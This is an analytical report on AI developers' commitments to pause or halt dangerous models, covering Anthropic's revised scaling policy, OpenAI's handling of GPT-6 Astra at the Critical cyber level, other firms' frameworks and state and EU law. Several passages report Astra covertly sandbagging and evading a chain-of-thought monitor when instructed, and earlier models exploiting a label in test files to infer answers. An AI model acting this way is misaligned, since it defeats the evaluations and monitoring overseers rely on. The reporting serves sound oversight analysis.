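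Anthropic would also need to know about competitors' unreleased models. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three new models between July and October 2026 and kept all of them in-house. Rivals could be doing the same, so public rankings are a poor guide to who is ahead. "Clear evidence" would probably have to come from the competitors, who have little reason to provide it.

Self-improvement could make the scenario more likely by giving Anthropic a clear lead just when it most needed to be careful. If a rival is three months behind and Anthropic's research doubles in speed while the rival's doesn't, then after six months Anthropic will have done twelve months of work at the old pace and the rival six, so the gap will have grown from three months to nine. But Anthropic's rivals are trying for the same acceleration, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

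Any delay would also shorten Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic stopped with a nine-month lead and considered anything under three months insignificant, it could wait at most six months before the obligation lapsed. That might be enough time to finish a set of tests, but it is probably too short to build security that can withstand attacks by states, which is part of what Anthropic recommends at this threshold.

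Anthropic would have commercial reasons to decide early that it had lost its lead. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as presenting self-improvement as the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Prospectuses are supposed to list business risks, so this does not prove that Anthropic would cheat. But the people who would decide whether the lead is still significant also run a company that has told shareholders it must stay ahead.

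Anthropic has not claimed that the lead scenario applies, and nothing public suggests that it does. The strong-measures scenario looks no closer, since even OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, does not think any laboratory has solved alignment. There is nothing to judge yet in either case. For upleveling, the verdict is *impossible to tell*, because Anthropic decides in private which of its competitors' measures are better and affordable.

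### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic probably did not break its promise as worded, because it was free to amend the old policy and had not declared that any of its models needed safeguards the company lacked.

Many critics object to what people had been led to believe about the policy more than to its wording. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and others say that Anthropic employees had told them the policy was a binding commitment. One critic recalls hearing in almost every such conversation that Anthropic might have made only vague promises about not advancing the state of the art, but that the scaling policy was explicit and people should hold the company to it. If these accounts are accurate, some people trusted, defended or joined Anthropic partly because of a promise that the company could delete. The accounts are recollections of private conversations, and they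 don't show that Anthropic told its staff to say this.

Holden Karnofsky, whose earlier work on if-then commitments helped to shape such policies, now works at Anthropic. Writing in a personal capacity on the day of the change, he said he expected some people to be upset about the move away from hard commitments. He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself. One critic accepted that Karnofsky's comments had been consistent, but another disagreed, citing his Carnegie Endowment paper in favour of if-then commitments.

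He answers the charge of breach better than the charge of bad timing. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and invoked the exit clause if a careless competitor made that necessary. Instead it removed the pledge when, by its own account, no competitor had yet done so, and nobody had to show that a particular rival was dangerous.

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the rewrite in a list of Anthropic's actions that made him question what kind of company it was. He said it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered with his own list of costly decisions, including strict filters on biology questions, the delay of Claude Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, whose *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes the exchange, accepts that these decisions cost Anthropic a lot, though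 he thinks circumstances forced some of them. The decisions are evidence that the company will give up money for safety, but they can't replace a rule that lets outsiders predict when it will do so again.

Amodei makes a broader defence in his November essay. He considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that careful companies can build it safely. If he is right about safety, a pledge to stop has less value than a pledge to be careful. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts that careful companies can build it safely more than he argues for it. He also thinks that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead induces others to race, and that even its best safety practice is far from adequate. They disagree about how hard the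 technical problem is, and rewording the policy would not settle that.

In their GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund say they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than keep commitments it won't follow. They value the Roadmaps and Risk Reports for their transparency, though both still rely largely on Anthropic's own account of itself. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adopting the new reporting. That worry seems justified, because any developer can argue that its rivals are careless, and none will stop if they all do.

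Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, called its February article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. That title overstates the change, since nine months later Anthropic chose to delay its next model. But a company under competitive pressure is least likely to pause when it has not promised to.

The policy may soon change again. In October Anthropic announced that it would produce a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In its November filing, Anthropic said it might update the Responsible Scaling Policy to preserve human control over the development of new models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. It did not commit in the filing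 to restoring an obligation to stop.

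## OpenAI's rule for models at the Critical level

OpenAI has a stop condition similar in kind to Anthropic's old pledge, and in 2026 it had to apply that condition to one of its models. The condition is in the Preparedness Framework, a safety framework that OpenAI published in December 2023 and rewrote in April 2025. The rewritten version requires OpenAI to "halt further development" once a model reaches the Critical level, until the company has specified safeguards for that level. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and it began releasing the model two days later. These steps can be reconciled with the rule, mainly because the rule requires less than it appears to.

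### From four levels to two

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models as low, medium, high or critical, with and without safety measures, in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI could develop a model further only if its rating with safety measures was high or below, and release it only if that rating was medium or below. A model rated critical without safety measures could therefore stay in development if those measures brought its rating down to high or below.

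OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the two lower levels and the double rating. A High model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. High models need security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model creates a kind of threat "with no ready precedent", and needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

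| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making one without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Finds unknown flaws and builds working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on such targets from a general goal |
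| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a sustained fivefold speed-up |

OpenAI's High and Critical cybersecurity levels are close. Both involve zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a High model might develop such exploits against well-defended systems, which already meets much of the Critical definition. To count as Critical, a model must also do this in many critical systems, for flaws of every severity and without human help.

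OpenAI made the Critical level in cybersecurity easier to reach in 2025. The 2023 version required zero-day exploits "across all software projects", unless the model could plan and execute novel attacks by itself. No model is likely to break all software, so this part of the trigger was close to unreachable. The 2025 version requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" ("hardened" means specially protected). Anthropic's rewordings mostly made its conditions harder to meet.

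The 2025 version also covers fewer areas. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying the problem needs remedies across society. It reclassified nuclear and radiological weapons, and a model's ability to copy and sustain itself, as research areas with no requirement to halt. Under the 2023 version, a model that could steal its own weights despite OpenAI's security would have counted as critical, but that ability alone no longer triggers a halt.

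### What has to stop

In 2023 OpenAI committed that, for any model whose risk would be Critical without safeguards, it would have enough safeguards "by the time we reach that risk level" to bring the risk down to High. Until then it would continue making models more capable only "if we can reasonably assure ourselves" that doing so was safe. It could still work on making models safer.

OpenAI illustrated the rule with a hypothetical case. Its safety team discovers a better way of prompting a model and forecasts that the next model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity when it finishes training, within six months. Once the chief executive agrees, this forecast is enough for OpenAI to stop training that model. Training can resume only when safeguards that would hold the risk at high are in place, not just planned.

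The 2025 wording sounds harsher, but it requires OpenAI to halt only until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Taken alone, this would let the company resume once it had written the standard, before building any of the protections. Another part of the framework partly closes this gap by requiring safeguards during development that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a Critical model, but OpenAI did not define "sufficiently". It also listed the halt in a table column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and a guideline is weaker than a commitment.

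In April 2025, OpenAI had no standard for Critical models. The appendix to its Preparedness Framework covers only High models, and OpenAI wrote that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". If a model had reached Critical soon afterward, OpenAI would have had to halt or write the standard very quickly.

### If a rival goes first

If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

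This condition is stricter than the exit clause in Anthropic's old policy, which could apply when a rival was merely on track to pass a threshold. Lower requirements would still make it easier for OpenAI to end a halt, because the standard it had to specify would be less demanding.

The condition about overall risk restrains OpenAI less than it seems to. Suppose a careless rival has raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe to 10 percent, and OpenAI judges that loosening its own safeguards would add half a percentage point, which it does not consider meaningful. If four other developers make the same judgement and loosen theirs, the total rises to 12.5 percent, a quarter higher, although no company considered its own contribution meaningful.

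Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without any public notice. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own staff, considers the baseline risk from other developers' models as one factor when it assesses whether a model's safeguards are adequate. OpenAI has to acknowledge an adjustment only when it makes one under the formal exit clause. It appears not to have used that clause for Astra, but outsiders cannot tell how much weight rivals' models had in the ordinary assessment.

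### Astra, from 7 August to 3 September

OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 6 August, after several days of tests on Astra, it concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI continued some work on Astra under stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection of the model's weights. It paused internal activities that did not yet meet these requirements. It also began monitoring the model's reasoning for risky behaviour whenever Astra worked as an agent, including in training and tests.

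According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), as of 18 August some Astra training and evaluations met the requirements and continued, while a "significant number" of workloads stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move. The monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covered.

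One of the new monitoring rules is a better stop condition than the halt rule. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The rule sets a deadline, specifies who must act and puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. But it covers only individual activities, and outsiders cannot see the alarms.

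The two-week training pause covered some of Astra's training, but it does not count as applying the Critical rule because OpenAI attributed it to the Hugging Face attack. On 1 September, four days after restarting its large run, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI therefore never publicly described Astra as Critical while describing its safeguards as inadequate.

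The release began on 3 September with selected organisations in a cybersecurity access programme, and paying ChatGPT users were to get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. The release came 27 days after the first public warning.

### Whether a halt was due

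Whether OpenAI was required to halt depends partly on when Astra met the trigger. Anthropic's old policy treated a threshold as crossed if the company could not show otherwise, which would have made the date 7 August. OpenAI has no such rule. It promises to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, and it requires extra safeguards for models that it forecasts will reach Critical. But it requires a halt only when a model has the capability itself, and it did not formally find that Astra did until 1 September. On a stricter reading, the trigger was met on 7 August, because Astra presumably already had the capability then.

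It also depends on whether OpenAI had specified Critical safeguards by then. On 7 August it was checking Astra work against new security requirements, so it had specified some safeguards. By 1 September it had added two general aims for Critical cyber models: to stop malicious people from using them for serious attacks, and to detect and contain harmful actions the models take on their own.

OpenAI had not published a Critical standard in the framework. On 18 August it promised to "evolve" the framework and said it needed an approach that went beyond the current version. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, did not mention a new edition and applied the April 2025 definition to Astra. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but the update seems not to have come in time.

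| When Astra met the trigger | Critical safeguards specified by then? | What the halt rule required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Yes | Nothing | Paused some of the work anyway |
| 7 August | No | A halt until it specified them | Paused some of the work and continued the rest |
| 1 September | Yes | Nothing | Released the model two days later |
| 1 September | No | A halt until it specified them | Released the model two days later |

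OpenAI breached the halt rule only if it had not specified Critical safeguards in time. Outsiders cannot establish whether it had, because OpenAI never published what a Critical standard must contain, and almost any set of measures could qualify. If OpenAI had specified the safeguards in time, the halt rule did not apply, and the pauses would have followed from the framework's other requirement, that a Critical model have adequate safeguards while still in development.

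The phrase "further development" is also unclear, since it could mean only work on the Critical model or also include successors built from it, such as the future versions of Astra whose training restarted on 28 August. Some readers expected the rule to require more than it did. Mowshowitz, comparing the two versions of the framework in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, wrote that at the critical level OpenAI should not train a model further and should ideally return to an earlier copy, or even delete the model if necessary.

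### How strong the evidence was

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's technical safety report on the model, gives fairly detailed evidence for the Critical designation. In the most telling tests, OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a web browser's protections in a build that lacked some of the usual defences, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also went from an ordinary user's access to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

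Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and a widely used cloud database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the "Elite" category.

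The two sets of results do not necessarily conflict. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without public internet access and on different targets. Still, OpenAI's definition requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, and its own expert tests covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have cited Irregular's findings to argue that Astra was only High, but it chose the designation that required more safeguards. This is good evidence that it did not reinterpret the threshold to avoid them.

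The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient is weaker. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into giving prohibited help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies tried to defeat the whole system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. But OpenAI published no pass mark in *Path to Astra*, so readers can't tell what result would have delayed the model.

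One of the main safeguards had also become less reliable. OpenAI monitors a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, for signs that it is about to do harm. At launch, OpenAI reported that Astra's monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what it is doing and why, had fallen. When testers told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught less than 11 percent of cases, compared with nearly all cases for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert underperformance by Astra.

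This affects OpenAI's decision about whether a model is Critical as well as the safeguards, because OpenAI relies on test results to make that decision. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Astra could obey instructions about what to include in its reasoning in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

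The worrying results came largely from experiments in which testers told Astra to evade them. OpenAI has some evidence that the model would not do so unprompted. In simulated hacking tests with tempting targets outside the assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol went after them 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

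### Did the condition work?

OpenAI can fairly claim that it followed its rule. It described the danger years in advance, found it in testing, and told the public within a day. It then paused work that did not meet the new requirements, used a lot of computing power for monitoring, and delayed the release while it strengthened the safeguards. It was competing with Anthropic and others at the time, so each week of delay was presumably expensive.

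OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, ran the decisive tests, set the security requirements and decided that it had met them. Outsiders contributed evidence, but OpenAI did not need their agreement to restart the large run or put the model on sale. The full halt that OpenAI had specified for a Critical model never took place.

The second account is the better guide to the next case. OpenAI took more care than the halt rule required, but under the same rule it could have declared itself satisfied two weeks earlier, and nobody outside the company could have shown that it was wrong. The verdict on the requirement to have safeguards during development is *met and acted on*, based on OpenAI's own assessment of those safeguards, while the verdict on the halt itself is *impossible to tell*.

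### The five questions

Outsiders can read the definition of Critical and some test results, but they cannot see whether a model is approaching the threshold during training. They learned of Astra's abilities when OpenAI chose to announce them.

The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI reported that the advisory group made a recommendation on Astra's public launch and that the company's leadership found the safeguards sufficient. *Path to Astra* does not name who approved the restart of the large run.

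Mowshowitz had criticised this arrangement when OpenAI first proposed it. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* he argued that the safety team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board should each be able to veto a risky release or further development. He compared OpenAI's design with the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers could advise against flying but could not prevent it. A veto would have made the advisory group's agreement necessary for the decision on Astra, though the group may well have agreed.

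The rule requires OpenAI to stop "further development" but does not list the activities this covers. OpenAI can resume once it has specified Critical safeguards and judged them sufficient. It can also loosen its requirements through the exit clause or amend the framework.

A breach has no consequence outside the company. Employees can report one, and OpenAI promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if it confirms the report. In 2023, OpenAI promised that qualified independent auditors would check its evaluations. The 2025 version provides for outside testing only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it, and only "when available and feasible".

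### The thresholds still ahead

OpenAI has more time to prepare a Critical standard for biology, and has started. It is developing four scenarios for how people might misuse a Critical model, and it held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists that helped it expand its list of possible safeguards. It has also published preliminary thresholds for four tests. Astra came closest on a test of predicting how well altered virus shells package their contents, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.

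These numbers make the biology trigger easier to check than the cybersecurity one, though OpenAI expects to change the tests and the thresholds. It has already retired two older tests. In one of them, some versions of the model had used a label in the test's files to work out how many answers were correct.

The self-improvement threshold could be much harder to act on in time. OpenAI rated Astra below even High in this area. One sign of Critical is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI has not defined further. The other is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and keeps up that pace for several months. Progress four times as fast as in 2024 would not meet this numerical test, whereas Anthropic's comparable threshold requires only a doubling of the rate of progress. If OpenAI did reach one generation every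 four weeks and waited three months to confirm the pace, its models would by then be three generations more advanced.

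## Stop clauses of other developers, and the laws that bear on them

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. That promise goes further than most of their own policies do now. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, as did Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, whose own policies range from a flat promise to pause to no mention of pausing.

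### What the companies promised at Seoul

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out the promise, which the British and South Korean governments arranged. The other nine signatories were Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and China's Zhipu.ai. Four more companies have joined since.

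Each signatory agreed to set its own thresholds for when a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Companies could consult their home governments but did not need anyone's approval. If a company published nothing, outsiders could see that it had missed the deadline but would have no threshold to hold it to.

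METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published policies by December 2025. Ten of the sixteen original signatories are on the list, along with Magic and Nvidia, which signed later. The other six original signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, are not.

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Two other Chinese developers, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, had none either. The institute also urged Mistral, the leading European developer, to publish a full framework.

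### The wording now in force

The current documents are Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, xAI's framework (2026), which took effect on 30 June, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), and Amazon's framework, which it wrote for the French summit and does not appear to have replaced.

| Developer | What it promises if the risk is too high | Does the promise cover training? | Do rivals' models matter? | Changes in 2025 and 2026 |
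|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Not to release the model outside the company; no promise to stop or pause | Only the security of the model weights | Yes, they can lower the safeguards required | Earlier wording about putting development on hold is gone |
| Meta, April 2026 | To continue development "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels" | Yes | No explicit excuse | Removed the words "stop development" from its introduction |
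| xAI, June 2026 | To proceed only if it has determined the risks "to be acceptable"; it "may" shut down a running system | Yes | No explicit excuse | No longer promises "quantitative thresholds" |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | "We will pause development and deployment" | Yes | They can lower a model's risk rating | Added loss of control and manipulation, without thresholds so far |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Not to deploy the model until it has adequate safeguards | No | They can make the threshold harder to reach | None known |

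Microsoft has the plainest stop clause of the five. It applies to any risk Microsoft finds it cannot sufficiently mitigate, and the pause lasts until "mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk". Microsoft's executives or their delegates approve deployment. The company does not specify what evidence would end a pause.

The trigger could also be too broad. Microsoft rates a model's autonomy as high if it can complete a range of general tasks that take a person several days, or the vast majority of coding tasks at an expert's level. Safeguards must then bring the rating down to medium or low. A filter can stop a model from giving weapons advice, but it is hard to see what would make a skilled coding model less autonomous without making it less useful. Read literally, the rule might require Microsoft to pause work on a model because it does the work customers want it for well.

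Microsoft would lose less from a pause than Anthropic or OpenAI would. Microsoft's framework covers its own most capable models, and other companies' models only if Microsoft substantially retrains them, using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, and could presumably continue to while its own were paused.

Meta weakened its wording in version 2, which it announced on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). In version 1.1, Meta had written that if a model reached the critical threshold and it could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development" and take the measures in a table. Version 2 has almost the same sentence but omits the commitment to stop development.

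Meta still includes a conditional halt further on, but describes it in two ways. The table allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which Meta does not define. The text below it requires safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower", which Meta does define. The table therefore leaves managers more room to continue. Meta also promises to protect the weights of a critical model only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", but does not qualify its promise this way for models at the less dangerous high level. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the level.

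xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has moved from numbers towards judgement. In both of its 2025 versions, from August and December, xAI (2025) said that it would set out "quantitative thresholds" for managing risk. The June 2026 version has risk tiers and safety margins but no published figures, so outsiders can no longer compare a test result with a limit. On the other hand, xAI now makes acceptable risk a precondition for public release and for further development. It does not name the person or body that decides what is acceptable.

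Google DeepMind built its policy around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company takes precautions. It sets an earlier alert threshold for each level and prepares a response plan when a model reaches that threshold. Earlier versions of the framework listed putting deployment or development on hold as a possible part of the plan. The current version mentions safeguards and, if the model still seems far from the critical level, moving the alert threshold. It no longer mentions a hold, though one is still possible in practice.

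Google DeepMind also sets looser conditions for training than for release. If a model could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, the company requires safeguards against misuse only before external release, and explicitly "not internal deployment or further development". It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. If a model could speed up AI research, the company also requires safeguards for high-risk internal uses, such as automating that research, but not for training the next model. Continued training requires only adequate security for the weights.

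Amazon's promise also covers only release, so both policies fall short of what the two companies signed in Seoul, where they agreed not to *develop* a model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds. Amazon cites the Seoul commitments as the origin of its framework. Neither company has publicly withdrawn from them, so the broader promise formally still stands, but neither has a written procedure for carrying it out.

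None of the five appears to have announced a risk it could not mitigate, so it is too early to judge whether they would keep these promises.

### How a rival's model enters the calculation

None of these policies has a separate exit clause like the one in OpenAI's framework. But rivals can affect the outcome through the way a company measures risk.

Amazon's threshold for weapons of mass destruction requires "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)", where uplift means how much better people do with the model than without it. In an invented example, 2 of 100 novices complete a test task with a search engine, 20 with a rival's public chatbot, and 25 with Amazon's new model. Amazon's model adds 23 successes over the search engine but only five over the chatbot. If the chatbot counts as a publicly available tool, Amazon could conclude that the uplift is not material.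 A model that would have needed safeguards if Amazon had released it before the rival's chatbot may therefore not need them if Amazon releases it afterward.

Microsoft could reason the same way, since it may compare its model with what is already available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. Google DeepMind and Meta use a stricter baseline. They compare a model with what people could do without generative AI or general-purpose AI, so a competitor's careless release doesn't change the threshold.

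Google DeepMind considers rivals' models later, when it decides what to do about a model that has crossed the threshold. It may judge the model's security adequate because it matches that of other models with similar abilities, and a release acceptable because similar models are already public with few safeguards. Regardless of what rivals have done, it may also accept weaker security if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

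Taking rivals' models into account is decently justified. A criminal who can download an equally capable model gains little by stealing Google's, so expensive security would give the public almost no protection. Google DeepMind writes that some precautions have much less value unless the whole industry adopts them. But "similar" can be interpreted broadly, and the least careful developer ends up setting the standard for everyone who catches up with it. The argument is also weakest when a company is ahead, because no equally dangerous model is yet available elsewhere.

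### What outside graders found

The three main comparisons of these policies measure different things. METR identifies what the texts have in common and gives no scores. It treats conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development as separate elements, and Amazon's and Microsoft's policies differ on this point.

Stelling and colleagues, who gave all twelve companies low scores, based their criteria on a scheme by Campos and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit. SaferAI also publishes its own ratings of AI companies. Because the two sets of ratings share a method, agreement between them adds little evidence for either.

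The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. Four of these concern safety frameworks, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs that process. The experts gave written reasons for their grades, and the institute averaged the grades without revealing which expert gave which.

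| Company | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four companies with the best grades, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the overall ranking in the same edition, partly because its new framework describes threats in more detail, although that framework omits the phrase "stop development". The grades are therefore a poor guide to whether a company would halt, because a company can raise its grade with thorough analysis while promising less.

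The grades have other limits. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored above zero without a published framework, largely because the reviewers gave credit for Chinese regulation. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its complaint that xAI had no procedure linking thresholds to release decisions concerns the previous version of xAI's framework. It did not grade Microsoft or Amazon.

### What the law can compel

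A company can abandon a voluntary policy whenever it wants. Three sets of rules now limit that freedom to different degrees, but none requires a company to adopt a stop clause like Microsoft's.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
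| What the largest developers must do | Publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents | Much the same, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents | Assess and reduce large-scale risks; those that signed the Code proceed only if they find the risks acceptable |
| Who sets the limits | The company | The company | The company, subject to scrutiny by the European Commission |
| Can the authorities take a model off the market? | No | No | Yes, in the EU |
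| May a company rewrite its policy? | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, if it explains the change to the Commission's AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a description of how they set thresholds, reduce catastrophic risks and decide whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The law does not set the thresholds or require a particular response when a model crosses one. But California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer fails to follow what it published. A developer also risks a penalty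 if it makes a materially false statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

To enforce Microsoft's pause clause under SB 53, the attorney general would have to show that Microsoft identified a risk, could not sufficiently mitigate it, and carried on. The second point is hard to prove because Microsoft decides what is sufficient. The best evidence would probably be internal messages or testimony from employees, whom the law protects if they report serious dangers. Before SB 53, no public official had clear grounds to look for such evidence, so the law makes a difference even when a promise is vague.

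A company can avoid a promised halt by changing its policy. If it finds on 1 May that a model has reached its threshold for a halt, it can delete the promise on 2 May and resume training on 3 May, and it need not publish the new text and its reasons until 1 June. The attorney general might argue that the published version still bound the company in the meantime, but the law leaves the company free to change its policy, and no court appears to have ruled on this. Microsoft now promises to publish material revisions within 30 days of adopting them, which is the legal limit. Anthropic's commitment to publish changes before they take effect is stricter.

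A company can also keep its legal commitments separate from its voluntary ones. OpenAI has written a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations, while its Preparedness Framework, which contains the halt rule, includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic has also published a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. If only the compliance document counts as the framework under SB 53, a company could break the voluntary one without breaching its duty to follow its framework, though the attorney general could still object if the company lied about it. By contrast, Microsoft lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code as reasons for revising the same document that contains its promise to pause, and xAI said in December 2025 that its single framework complied with SB 53.

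SB 53 may therefore discourage the clearest promises, since a company can be fined for breaking a precise commitment but not for writing that it "may" act. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published their weaker wording in the first half of 2026, after the law took effect. The timing is at most weak evidence that the law caused the change, because competition gives companies the same motive, and Microsoft revised its policy to fit the law and still has a promise to pause.

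New York came closest to an American rule on stopping. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of the developer's own policy. The final law dropped that prohibition and largely follows California's approach, but sets higher fines for repeat violations and creates a state office to oversee developers.

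EU rules go further because they apply whether or not a company has made any promise. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to the public. Developers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take measures such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, and must add safeguards and reassess the risks before going on.

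Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's requirements. Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the AI Office sees its full framework and can question it. If the Commission has serious concerns about a model, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU. It has no comparable power to stop a training run outside the EU, although the developer's duties also apply before release.

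The fines are also large enough to matter. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, a 3 percent fine would be $600 million, equal to 600 maximum penalties in California.

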